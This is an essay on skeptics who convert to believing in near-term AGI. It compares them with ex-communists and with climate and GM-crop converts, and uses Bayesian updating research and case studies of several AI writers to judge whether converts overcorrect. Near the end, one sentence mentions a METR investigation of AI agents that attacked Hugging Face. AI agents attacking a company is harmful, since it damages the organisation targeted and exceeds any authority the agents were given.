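In Arendt's terms, Knuth is a former skeptic at most, since he wrote a cheerful note and postponed the larger question. Hinton has made a public role out of his warnings since he left Google. That role would make it more awkward for him to change his mind again, though it doesn't make him wrong.

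### What the ex-communists knew

Koestler claimed that ex-communists were the only people on the anti-communist side "who know what it's all about". Deutscher replied that they knew least of all, and compared Koestler to a patient in shock who claims to be the only person who understands surgery. He thought the ex-communists were too upset to understand what had happened to them, and most of them, apart from Silone, had only been on the party's literary fringe.

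Both men were exaggerating. Silone described a meeting at which communist leaders were asked to condemn a document by Trotsky that none of them had read. When he objected, someone explained that the vote was about which Russian faction to support and that documents were irrelevant. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from party newspapers.

The Soviet Union flattered visiting writers and paid some of them well. When Koestler toured the country in the early 1930s, the state paid him generously for his work. He later explained that people at banquets seemed to know a foreign author's books by heart because officials had briefed them, and that a vain author would never suspect it. Gide received similar treatment in 1936, and it repelled him because his hosts were offering him the privileges he had hoped communism would abolish.

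A journalist who visits an AI lab has a version of Koestler's problem, although companies don't run police states. The hosts choose which system to demonstrate and which staff the journalist can talk to, and early access is flattering. A writer whose mind is changed by such a visit should tell readers who chose the examples.

The ex-communists often suffered for what they said. Gide's allies on the left attacked him when he published his criticisms, and Wright's former comrades threw him out of a May Day parade. Koestler lived with the memory of keeping silent while the regime killed people he knew.

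Most AI converts differ from Koestler in what they learned before changing their minds. He learned about the Communist Party during his seven years as a communist, while AI skeptics mainly learn the arguments for doubt. The closest equivalents to Koestler are people who leave an AI company and describe it, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic.

### Muller and the temperature record

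In July 2012 Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, published a New York Times article titled "The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic", in which he called himself a converted skeptic. Three years earlier, he wrote, problems in previous studies had made him doubt that global warming existed. He now thought it was real and that people were causing almost all of it.

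Climate skeptics had complained that many weather stations were badly placed and that cities had grown up around others, which could make a warming trend look larger than it was. They also objected that researchers had built the temperature record from only some of the available stations and had adjusted the readings. Muller and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to check these complaints. The team collected about 1.6 billion measurements from some 39,000 stations and worked out how to combine many short and broken records into one.

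To test for the effect of cities, the researchers compared stations in very rural places with the full set and found almost no difference in the trend. Poorly placed stations showed about the same warming as well-placed ones. Land temperatures had risen by about 1.5°C over 250 years, including roughly 0.9°C in the last 50.

The team then looked for a cause by fitting a simple equation to the temperature curve. Leaving out the details, it was

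temperature = a + b × log(carbon dioxide) − c × (volcanic dust)

where a, b and c are numbers chosen to fit the data. The logarithm is there because each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming. Volcanoes accounted for brief cold spells, carbon dioxide matched the long rise, and adding the sun's activity made almost no difference.

Berkeley Earth's evidence that the land had warmed is much stronger than its evidence about the cause. It used a new method and more stations, and its results agreed with those of three earlier groups. Its case for human responsibility rested on a match between two curves, but many other things also rose over those 250 years. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had worked on the project's earlier papers, thought this analysis was far too simple and declined to be an author. Other scientists had better evidence of human responsibility,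 such as the pattern of warming at different heights in the atmosphere.

Critics also asked whether Muller had ever been a skeptic. In 2003 he wrote in Technology Review that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would probably prove to be the greatest pollutant in human history. A year later he attacked the "hockey stick", a well-known graph showing temperatures rising sharply in the twentieth century after a long, fairly level period. In 2011 he told the Huffington Post that he had never been a skeptic, "only a scientific skeptic". He seems to have thought the danger was real while doubting particular pieces of evidence, a respectable position that makes his conversion much less dramatic.

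Whether Muller's doubts were real hardly matters for the temperature record, because Berkeley Earth published its data and code and anyone can check the results. His reputation did affect who was willing to listen beforehand. The blogger Anthony Watts, who had organised a survey of badly placed stations, promised in March 2011 to accept whatever the project found, even if it proved him wrong. When the results came out that October, he disputed the methods.

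### Lynas and genetically modified crops

Lynas told the Oxford Farming Conference in January 2013 that he had been wrong about GM crops, but he presented no new data. He apologised for tearing up crops and for helping to start the anti-GM movement in the 1990s. In 2008 he was still attacking GM crops in the Guardian, although by his own account he had done no academic research on them.

Several other campaigners replied that he had taken part in the movement but wasn't one of its founders, and accused him of exaggerating his old role. He did help destroy crops. He had already defended GM crops in his 2011 book *The God Species*, so the speech was a less sudden reversal than some listeners thought.

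Critics accused Muller of exaggerating his earlier doubts and Lynas of exaggerating his past importance. If either man did exaggerate, that would make his change of side more newsworthy, but it would not affect land temperatures or crop safety. Lynas's change of side did, however, make his arguments seem stronger in the video experiment.

Lynas was honest to admit that he hadn't read the research. The admission also makes his conversion weaker evidence that GM crops are safe, because an uninformed opinion is easy to overturn. His conversion mostly shows that he should have looked at the studies earlier. A listener who wants to know whether the crops are safe still has to look at the studies too.

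### Investigators and witnesses

Muller was a convert and an *investigator*, because he produced evidence that others could check without trusting him. Lynas was a *witness* who told people what he used to think and what had changed his mind. A witness can still provide valuable facts, as Silone did, but listeners have to trust the witness to report them accurately.

| Convert | What they add to their change of mind | What readers must take on trust |
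|---|---|---|
| Muller | A new analysis of the temperature record | Very little |
| Silone | First-hand reports of closed meetings | That he remembered and reported them accurately |
| Lynas | Directions to other people's research | His account of his own past |
| Knuth | A solution to an open problem | How hard the problem was |
| Hinton | An argument about how machines learn | His sense of how fast they will improve |
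| Roose | What insiders told him, and his own use of AI | That the insiders are sincere and well informed |
| Kurtz | Very little beyond Shumer's essay | Shumer's account of his apps |

Most AI converts describe what they saw AI do. Knuth, though only for one problem, comes closest to Richard Muller, the climate skeptic whose own research changed his mind. METR's researchers also resemble Muller, since the acceleration they measured at Anthropic surprised them, but they published a partly redacted report instead of a story about themselves.

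A columnist could do something similar on a small scale. Before trying a new model, they could write down what result would change their mind. They could then list 40 ordinary tasks, toss a coin to decide which to do with AI, and ask an editor to judge the work without knowing which tasks used it. If they published all the results, including the failures, readers would learn more than from an account of one astonishing afternoon with the model.

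Even a careful trial like that would mostly show whether AI is useful to columnists. Muller was asking about temperatures that people had already recorded, but predictions about what AI will do in 2029 can't be checked yet.

### What it costs to change sides now

People are less likely to fake a risky conversion, but the risk can change a lot within a few years. When Chambers described the Soviet spy network to an official in Roosevelt's administration in 1939, he took a serious risk, and little came of it. By 1953, when Arendt wrote to Jaspers, people who refused to testify about their communist past could lose their jobs, so they had good reason to break with communism publicly whether or not they had changed their minds. The same declaration was much stronger evidence of a sincere change of mind in 1939 than in 1953.

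A writer who comes to believe in near-term AGI in 2026 will probably face some backlash. Readers who subscribed for the skepticism may leave, and colleagues who dislike AI may think less of the writer. Roose has received abuse online. The backlash also depends on where the writer lives and works. Roose's view is ordinary among engineers in San Francisco but might be embarrassing in a university literature department.

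Changing sides can also bring rewards. Shumer's essay reached tens of millions of screens, and Roose's interest in AGI has led to a book. AI companies may also be more willing to talk to a writer who takes their forecasts seriously. Similarly, Lynas later became a fellow at the Cornell Alliance for Science, a programme set up with Gates Foundation money to promote agricultural biotechnology. He may well have taken the post because he believed in the work, but anyone who treats the friends he lost as evidence of his sincerity should also consider the job he gained.

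Gary Marcus would risk far more than Kurtz did, because he has spent years arguing that large language models won't lead to AGI. If he announced that they were about to, he would disappoint many of his readers and delight his opponents, but he would also get the biggest headlines of his career.

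## Do converts overcorrect?

If Gary Marcus announced that AGI was near, someone would accuse him of swinging from one extreme to the other, much as Deutscher accused the ex-communists. The size of the change wouldn't show whether the accusation was fair. People overcorrect when they change a belief more than the new evidence justifies, and some evidence justifies a very large change. A lottery player who is nearly certain they lost, and then finds their numbers in the results, should become nearly certain they won.

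Odds give a rough check on whether a convert has overcorrected. A skeptic who goes from 5% to 80% on near-term AGI has moved from odds of 1:19 to 4:1. Justifying that change takes evidence 76 times as likely to appear if AGI is near as if it isn't. A product launch seems unlikely to provide evidence that strong.

But the skeptic may have learned more than the latest news. Suppose the public evidence already supported a 30% chance that AGI is near, but the skeptic put it at 5% because they hadn't kept up. Then a new model comes out with abilities that are three times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. Well-informed people go from 30% to 56%. If the skeptic also catches up on everything they missed, they go from 5% to 56%, as though the new model had multiplied their odds by 24. Colleagues who think the model was the only cause will call this an overreaction, but the evidence supports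 56%, and the skeptic would have overcorrected only by going higher, to 80% for example.

### How far a skeptic can expect to move

A rational person can sometimes predict which way their own beliefs will move. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked on AI risk for years, explains this in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, correcting the view people sometimes express that such a person would already have moved them. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, has a 99% chance of seeing their credence rise to 100% and a 1% chance of seeing it fall to zero. The direction is very predictable, but the average of the two outcomes is still 99%, and only this average has to match what the person believes now.

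The rule limits how often a skeptic should become a believer. A well-calibrated person is someone whose credences match how often things turn out to be true. Take 1,600 unrelated claims to which such a person gives 5%. About 80 of them are true. Some of the 1,600 will later rise to 80%, and four in five of those must be true. At most 100 claims can therefore make the climb, because 100 × 0.80 already accounts for all 80 true ones. In general,

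chance of reaching the higher credence ≤ present credence ÷ higher credence

which here is 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or one time in sixteen. Carlsmith puts it as a limit on multiplication: nobody should see more than a 50% chance that their credence will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold.

| Credence now | Should reach 20% at most | Should reach 50% at most | Should reach 80% at most |
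|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 time in 20 | 1 time in 50 | 1 time in 80 |
| 5% | 1 time in 4 | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 16 |
| 10% | 1 time in 2 | 1 time in 5 | 1 time in 8 |

These limits are still generous, because they assume that confidence falls to zero for every claim that doesn't reach the higher level. If confidence in the others settles at 3% instead, someone who starts at 5% should reach 80% only about one time in 38.

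Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely should also think it very unlikely that they will ever become much more worried. Carlsmith considers the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in five million. Anyone who accepts that estimate should see at most one chance in 10,000 that they will ever raise it to even 0.2%. Likewise, a pessimist who is 99.99% certain of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

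The rule also applies to skeptics who are waiting for a particular sign. Suppose someone puts the chance of AI catastrophe below 0.1% but says that a paper in Nature would raise their estimate above 1%. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper within a decade, their estimate should already be above 0.1%.

### Being surprised by what one expected

Carlsmith's essay is about whether AI will be catastrophic, not whether AGI is near, but the same arithmetic applies to both beliefs. He wrote it because he kept seeing people become much more worried when an impressive new model came out, even though they had expected such models.

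He illustrates the mistake with GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time. Suppose you are 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, you would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your credence today should be

0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%

If someone asks you in advance, though, you may just consult your feelings, notice no fear, and answer 10%. When the model arrives and is as good as you expected, you become frightened and say 50%. The model's quality can explain a rise from 42% to 50%, but the rise from 10% to 42% happened because your first answer was too low.

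Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. His 2021 report put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build advanced AI systems capable of acting on their own plans by then at 65%. Together, these figures imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems were built. He was therefore predicting that when he saw machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be 92% sure that things would be fine. On reflection, he expected to be much more scared than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe, a change that by his own rule he should have thought less than 50% likely.

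A smaller example shows the mistake more clearly. In April 2023 Carlsmith opened a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to believe that he too lives in a simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he had agreed, so nothing in the paper should have surprised him.

Many AI converts may make the mistake of changing their minds over progress they had already predicted. A columnist might write for two years that chatbots improve every few months, then announce that the latest improvement has changed everything. Seeing that improvement in person can make the forecast feel real, but the feeling isn't further evidence.

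The rule shows that one of the two credences was wrong, but not which one. Carlsmith usually trusts his later, closer view. He says that his future self will have more data, and that a soldier at the front understands what a casualty is better than a journalist with the correct count. But he also mentions people with a phobia of flying, whose estimate of the chance of a crash shoots up once they board. They should ignore the later estimate. Whether the convert's mistake was the old doubt or the conversion depends on whether trying a new AI model is more like reaching the front or boarding the plane.

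It can be reasonable to become more worried even when you predicted that you would. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. A mile on, you will see a sign if the river is safe. Most likely you won't see it, and your chance of dying will rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive and probably be harmless should expect to grow a little more worried as it approaches, but shouldn't expect to end up putting the risk at 50%.

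### Measuring a belief that swings

The one-in-sixteen limit looks only at where a belief starts and how high it gets. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that uses every step along the way. The two economists wanted to judge whether someone was changing their mind rationally without having to decide what each piece of news was worth. They define two quantities:

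movement = the sum of (new credence − old credence)² over all the changes

uncertainty = credence × (1 − credence)

Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when someone thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and zero when they are sure it is true or sure it is false. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for a rational person, the expected movement in their beliefs equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. So people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

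In their example, someone watches two fair coin tosses and wonders whether both will be heads. The person starts at 25%, with uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the credence drops to zero, for movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, the credence rises to 50% and the second toss sends it to zero or 100%, for total movement of 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty.

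Now take a writer whose credence in near-term AGI starts at 10%, jumps to 70% after a striking demonstration, falls to 20% after a disappointing release and rises to 80% with the next model. The movement is

0.60² + 0.50² + 0.60² = 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.97

At 10%, the writer's uncertainty was 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. News can't remove more uncertainty than the writer started with, so the expected total movement is at most 0.09, however long the writer follows AI. The writer has moved nearly 11 times that much. Their uncertainty at 80% is 0.16, so they are also less certain than when they began.

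A rational person could still show this much movement after an unusual run of news. Since movement is never negative, the chance of seeing 0.97 or more could be as high as 0.09 ÷ 0.97, or about 9%. For a person who starts at 10%, Augenblick and Rabin would reject rationality at the usual 5% level only if movement exceeded 1.64, a threshold they consider very cautious.

A stricter calculation applies the earlier limit to each change in belief. A rational person at 10% reaches 70% at most one time in seven, falls from there to 20% at most three times in eight, and climbs back to 80% at most one time in four. The whole sequence therefore has at most about one chance in 75. This isn't conclusive, because anyone who does this calculation has picked the pattern after seeing it. Among a few hundred perfectly rational writers, a handful could have a history this odd.

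The movement test is also better at catching people who go back and forth than people who convert once. A skeptic who rises from 10% to 80% in seven equal steps has total movement of only 0.07, which is below the expected maximum. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting a drift towards one answer. The simple limit is more informative for a typical conversion story, because it allows a rise from 10% to 80% at most one time in eight, however many steps it takes.

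### Why a wave of converts proves little

Counting many converts does not solve the problem of a single unusual history, because the skeptics all answered the same question after seeing the same models. Suppose 100 skeptics were all at 5% and 40 of them are now at 80%. Forty is well above the limit of about six, but that limit is an average over everything that might have happened. All 100 could be right to convert together if strong evidence for near-term AGI turned up, and almost none would convert if it didn't. A wave of conversions in 2026 could therefore be a rational response to unusual news or a fashion. To tell calibration from luck, researchers would need the same people's credences on many unrelated questions.

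The mistake may also lie in the earlier doubt. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who starts from the wrong credence but handles new evidence perfectly will, on average, drift towards the credence they should have had. A skeptic who started at 5% when 30% was right will therefore tend to fail the movement test, even though they have made no mistake since.

Carlsmith worries that people who learn these rules will use them as an excuse not to change their estimates. Someone who once gave Thorstad's one in five million, and now finds 20% more sensible, could reason that they had been almost certain they would never reach 20%. He thinks they should change their estimate anyway, because the old number was probably too low. He did the same with his own 5%, writing, "Best to just say oops, and to try to be righter."

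### What people do with striking evidence

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than they should have, which is a modest excess. Those who moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, so some people seem more prone to large changes of mind. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount on average.

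In 1992, the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed an explanation for why people are sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident. They distinguished the *strength* of evidence, or how extreme it is, from its *weight*, or how reliable it is, and argued that people respond mostly to strength. A glowing reference from someone who barely knows the candidate, for example, has high strength and low weight.

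*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) includes an early draft of the experiments. Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times in five, without knowing which side. They saw the results of some spins and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. In one experiment, 16 students started with no reason to prefer either side. In another, before showing any spins, the researchers told students how likely the coin was to favour heads, and 20 of them considered a coin with a 10% chance of favouring heads.

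| Probability before the spins | Result | Correct answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 heads in 3 spins | 77% | 85% |
| 50% | 10 heads in 17 spins | 77% | 59.5% |
| 50% | 19 heads in 33 spins | 88% | 60% |
| 10% | 5 heads in 10 spins | 10% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 8 heads in 10 spins | 55% | 80% |

The first two results are equally good evidence, because each has three more heads than tails, but the students found three heads in a row far more convincing. In the first experiment, the strength of the evidence had nearly six times as much influence as its weight, although the two should have counted equally.

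The last row is the closest to an AI conversion. Students who should have moved from 10% to 55% went to 80%. The row above it is stranger, because the students more than doubled the probability even though five heads in ten spins favour neither side. They gave too little weight to the starting probability, a mistake known as base-rate neglect. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) explains that this can make people overreact to new information even though their beliefs are too moderate on average.

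A coin experiment differs from a columnist's change of mind. The researchers gave the students their 10%, whereas a columnist may have defended their own estimate in print and be reluctant to give it up. The samples were also small. But *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports the same pattern in a separate experiment and in betting and financial markets. People overreact to slightly informative evidence and underreact to very informative evidence.

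Together, these findings suggest that an AI skeptic could make two opposite mistakes. They could update too little over years of slowly rising benchmark scores, which are like a long series of spins with slightly more heads than tails. They could then update too much after one astonishing afternoon with a new model, which is like three heads in a row. The second mistake would partly offset the first, so their credence at the end of that afternoon might be about right, even though anyone who saw only the afternoon would think they had overreacted.

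### The zeal of religious converts

Converts have a reputation for being more fervent than lifelong believers. Pew Research Center's *The “Zeal of the Convert”* (2009) tested this with a large 2007 survey of Americans, comparing people who had joined their current religion from another one, or from none, with people who still belonged to the religion they grew up in.

The reputation was true, but Pew called the differences "generally very small". Converts were ahead on all six measures, by five to nine percentage points. 82% of converts were absolutely certain that God exists, compared with 77% of non-converts, and 27% thought theirs was the one true faith, compared with 22%. Among Mormons, though, those raised in the faith were more likely than converts to attend services regularly and to think theirs was the one true faith.

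The widest gap was in how often people talked about their beliefs. About 29% of converts shared their views on God at least once a week, compared with 20% of the others. This may partly explain converts' reputation for zeal. If converts talk more, outsiders will hear from the keenest of them more often and overestimate how fervent the rest are. AI converts who publish columns are presumably among the keenest too.

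Even the small gaps may not come from overcorrection. People who change religion probably cared about religion to begin with, while those who stay in their childhood faith include people who never gave it much thought. The survey is a reason not to assume that converts are zealots, but it can't show whether their beliefs went too far, because it had no way to measure how much certainty about God would have been correct.

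### Forecasters of AI

Forecasts about AI are a better test because they can eventually turn out right or wrong. So far, they don't suggest that people in general have become too excited. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert in its regular AI surveys was substantially underestimating progress. METR's researchers also hadn't expected the acceleration they measured at Anthropic. If well-informed people are still revising their views too slowly, some of the skeptics who changed their minds quickly may have reached the right answer sooner.

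That helps converts less than it seems to, because benchmark progress isn't the same as AGI. An expert can be too pessimistic about next year's test scores and still be right that AGI is decades away.

The forecasting website Metaculus collects forecasts of when "weakly general AI", something closer to AGI, will arrive. The median date moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while many writers were announcing that they had come to believe. On 26 July 2026, the median from about 1,800 forecasters was August 2028. Perhaps the forecasters had been too excited in 2025 and were calming down.

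But part of a shift like this is automatic. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year that it hasn't already arrived. Each year without AGI then pushes their median date back by a year, even though their view of the technology hasn't changed. If their median moves back by only six months in a year, they have become more optimistic about the pace of AI. It is therefore better to judge overcorrection by the probability they give to a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030, than by their median date.

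### From "it did my task" to "AGI is near"

Some converts get good evidence for one belief about AI and then announce a different one. This mistake has little to do with how confident they are.

Suppose a columnist thinks there is a 40% chance that AI would be useful in their work and a 10% chance that AGI is near. They give a new model a week's research, and it does the job well. With invented numbers, the same success bears on the two beliefs very differently:

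| Belief | Chance of success if true | Chance of success if false | Likelihood ratio | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is useful in my work | 95% | 5% | 19 | 40% | 93% |
| AGI is near | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 10% | 13% |

The columnist should become much more confident that AI is useful but hardly more confident that AGI is near, because a model could easily be good at research even if AGI were decades away. If they come away 93% sure that AI is useful, they have judged the evidence correctly. If they then write that AGI is near, they are making a separate claim that the same evidence barely supports.

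The slide and excess confidence can each occur without the other. A programmer who thinks AI makes them ten times as productive, when the true figure is two, is overconfident but hasn't made the slide. A columnist who says "it did my research, so AGI is perhaps 40% likely" has made the slide, because 40% is far more than a week's research supports, even if it may sound modest.

The two mistakes need different remedies. Telling the columnist to be less sure would only turn the 40% into 30%. It would help more to ask how likely the model would have been to do the job if AGI were *not* near. Griffin and Tversky found that people tend to skip this question. In another of their experiments, students judged how well the spins fitted the kind of coin they had in mind and largely ignored how well they fitted the alternative. This made the students slightly too confident when the two kinds of coin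 were nearly alike.

Shumer at least states a link between his apps and everyone else's jobs, so Kahn could dispute it. When converts describe only the task that astonished them, many readers probably assume the link without realising it.

### How far AI converts have moved

Nobody appears to have measured AI skeptics' credences before and after they converted, so we don't know whether converts overcorrect as a group. Their stories rarely include these numbers. Roose, for example, doesn't say how probable he thought near-term AGI was when he scoffed at it.

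Carlsmith is unusual in having published a number and then said how it changed. His estimate rose from 5% to somewhere above 10%, which could happen to a well-calibrated person nearly half the time. A rise to 80% would need explaining, but his was far smaller. Still, he is one careful philosopher estimating the risk of catastrophe, so his case is a poor guide to newspaper columnists.

His essay prompted at least one person to prepare for their own conversion. The forum post *Some of my predictable updates on AI* sets out what its writer expected to happen in AI over the next year or so, and how they should change their views if they were wrong. The writer called the forecasts speculative and imprecise and posted them unfinished. Even so, a few hundred posts like that, from people who later converted and people who didn't, would reveal more about overcorrection than stories written afterwards.

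The experiments give some reason to expect a convert to overshoot just after a single striking experience, especially if their credence was low to begin with. Whether their credence is still too high a year later is a separate question. A columnist whose credence rose to 80% after one afternoon with a new model might be back at 40% by the following spring, but few people write a second column to report the change.

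## What do changes of mind in other directions show?

The blogger Alexey Guzey reported changing back in *How my views on AI changed every year 2017-2024*. He had meant to write a piece called "why i no longer believe in AGI", but remembered that he had changed his mind about it around five times and published the whole history instead.

Writers like Guzey make a useful comparison group. If people who end up doubtful, frightened or cheerful use the same devices as the new believers in AGI, readers can't tell from those devices who is right. But a few examples can't show which direction is most common.

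### Changing sides several times

| When | Guzey's view | What he says moved him |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AGI is decades away | Machine learning lectures that seemed to have little to do with learning |
| 2019 | Briefly more hopeful, then not | AI victories at Dota and StarCraft, then a video arguing that the StarCraft program won through speed, not strategy |
| 2022 | AGI is a few years away | The image generator DALL-E, an early GPT-4, and people he met at a conference |
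| 2023 | AGI is a very successful meme | ChatGPT kept failing to follow simple instructions |
| 2025 | ChatGPT understands what it reads | A logic puzzle, reasoning models, a new job and a new girlfriend |

The most useful part of Guzey's account is his admissions about evidence he ignored. In autumn 2022 he and Jacob Buckman planned to train a neural network to play chess like people rated 1000, 1100 and 1200, then ask it to play like someone rated 1300. Guzey expected it to do this fairly well, and Buckman didn't. Guzey dropped out and Buckman finished the experiment. The network failed, but Guzey dismissed the result. He also thought about rewatching a video that had once convinced him GPT-3 was only recombining its training data, but he was anxious that he might be wrong again and put it off until he had stopped believing in AGI.

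In December 2022 he wrote down some forecasts, including that he would use GPT-4 for at least 30 minutes a day once it came out. Almost a year and a half after its release, his median daily use was zero minutes. Without the written forecast, he could easily have remembered expecting less.

Then he changed his mind again. Guzey, in *Why I believe in AGI (again)*, recalls laughing in September 2024 at a post in which OpenAI's o1 model missed the trivial solution to a logic puzzle. In April 2025 he tried the puzzle on the newer o3, which made the same mistake. He asked it to read the question more carefully, it got the answer, and he decided that it had understood all along. (Asking a model to read again also hints that its first answer was wrong, so this is weaker evidence than he suggests.)

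He explains openly why the puzzle looked different to him the second time. OpenAI had fired him in late 2023, and he thinks he had something like a nervous breakdown and stopped thinking about AI. In January 2025 he got a job there again. He had also started dating someone who used ChatGPT for about 12 hours a day. He finds it remarkable how differently he now interprets the same evidence.

If someone takes the same failure as evidence that a model is stupid one year and clever the next, something other than the failure must have changed their mind. Guzey does have some new evidence, because ChatGPT can now do most of the simple tasks he had collected as examples of its failures. But neither he nor his readers can easily separate the effect of that evidence from the effects of the job and the girlfriend. In 2024 he warned that he might have talked himself into skepticism because he couldn't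 get into an AI company. That now looks like a good guess, but the same suspicion applies to the belief he regained after OpenAI hired him.

The word "again" also makes his return sound more complete than it was. In January 2023 he wanted to join OpenAI to stop AI from destroying the world. In 2025 he called progress much smoother than anyone had expected, doubted that "general intelligence" exists, and said it doesn't matter when AGI arrives. The movement test was designed for histories like his, but it requires probabilities, which he doesn't give.

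### An enthusiast who became more doubtful

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on his podcast, calls himself "AI forward" in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) and says he has probably spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for the show. This adds to his credibility in the same way as a debunker's admission that they once believed in telepathy, since nobody can easily accuse him of disliking AI or not having tried it.

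His experience with the tools "extended my timelines", though he doesn't say what they were before. He rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post. He argues that the main problem is that they don't improve with practice as an employee does. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes, a method that wouldn't teach anyone to play, however good the notes were.

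Patel and Guzey were judging some of the same models that spring, and Patel was also impressed by o3, writing, "It's actually reasoning!" But Guzey was asking whether a model could understand a text, while Patel was asking whether it could learn a job. They could both be right, even though Guzey's essay encourages readers to believe in AGI and Patel's to expect a wait.

In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler dismissed Patel's difficulties as a "Skill Issue" and thought they were to be expected after only 100 hours of tinkering. He may be right about some of them. But if people credit the model for every success and blame the user for every failure, using AI can only make them more impressed by it.

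Many others became less excited in 2025. Rob Wiblin, in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, includes himself among those who got "super excited" when reasoning models arrived. They had hoped that training on maths and code, where a computer can check the answers, would also improve performance on messier work. Their excitement wore off as that hope faded.

Patel also said he would take an even bet on 2028 for AI that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish, and on 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected AGI "in the next decade or two". He predicted that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on learning from experience, but that he would still be saying "we're not at AGI yet".

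Less than a year after his December prediction, he was making forecasts that are hard to reconcile with it. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes him in October as saying that systems matching humans "across all cognitive domains" are a couple of years away. In November, The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quoted his forecast that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

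Because Patel had explained his doubts, readers of his new forecast know to ask whether models can now learn on the job or whether he thinks that matters less than he used to. One reason he gave in October was that someone at Anthropic had told him AI would beat humans at AI research within nine months, but that person couldn't say why, so it doesn't help much.

### From hope to alarm, and from scorn to hope

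In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) describes how he went from being excited about AI to being extremely worried about it. He takes one subject at a time, explaining what he used to think and why he stopped. He used to reason that people had automated 99% of the jobs of 1790 and become richer, so there would probably be something for him to do after AGI. He abandoned this argument because a truly general AI could do the new jobs too. Workers would then lose the power to strike, and a state that no longer needed them might not bother to support them.

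He also used to assume that people would want to stay in control of AI. He changed his mind through what he calls a "slow, gradual accumulation of tiny little grains of evidence". People let AI write their blog posts, code and even a paper arguing against using AI in mathematics, and many treat ChatGPT as an oracle. He thinks they will hand over larger decisions just as willingly.

Small pieces of evidence can justify a large change of mind. If each piece multiplies the odds by only 1.1, then 24 independent pieces multiply them by nearly ten. But Borretti's pieces of evidence aren't independent, since AI-written blog posts and AI-written code may both just show that the tools are cheap and convenient. A person who lets AI draft an email may still object strongly to letting it run the country. Someone who has started to worry will also notice more of this kind of evidence.

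dossier.today's *The Techno-Optimists Are Right*, subtitled "Why I Changed My Mind on AI", is a more conventional conversion story with a cheerful ending. The writer used to sigh when people mentioned AI and put it in the same category as the metaverse and NFTs. "I was wrong," the writer says, and fellow skeptics will have to reach the same conclusion sooner than they expect. The change came through regular use. Research that had taken hours or days now took minutes, and design work became cheaper and better.

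The essay then says that history proves the "doomers" wrong, because the industrial revolution built the modern world instead of impoverishing humanity. This is very close to the view Borretti gave up. The writer doesn't answer Borretti's worry about AI that can do every new job, and says only that AI multiplies human intelligence rather than replacing it, which fairly describes how the writer uses AI now.

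The writer's evidence doesn't support the attack on doomers either. People who think AI will be dangerous also expect it to be very useful, so fast research is about equally likely whether they are right or wrong. Fast research is good evidence against the writer's old view that AI was empty hype. A commenter who was worried about surveillance made much the same objection, saying that very few opponents of AI deny how efficient it could be.

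### One form for opposite conclusions

Borretti and the techno-optimist can't both be right about the danger. Yet both admit they used to think otherwise, give their old reasons, and say no single moment changed their minds. A reader who found such a confession convincing in itself would have to accept both conclusions, or let the order in which they read the essays decide between them.

A writer's conversion is almost no evidence without a count of changes in every direction. What else the writer offers matters more, and this varies a lot between essays. Patel makes an argument about learning on the job and two dated bets. Borretti makes an argument about political power and links to METR's investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Guzey gives a puzzle that anyone can try on a chatbot. The techno-optimist reports faster work but doesn't say how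 they measured it.

### Accounts that readers can check

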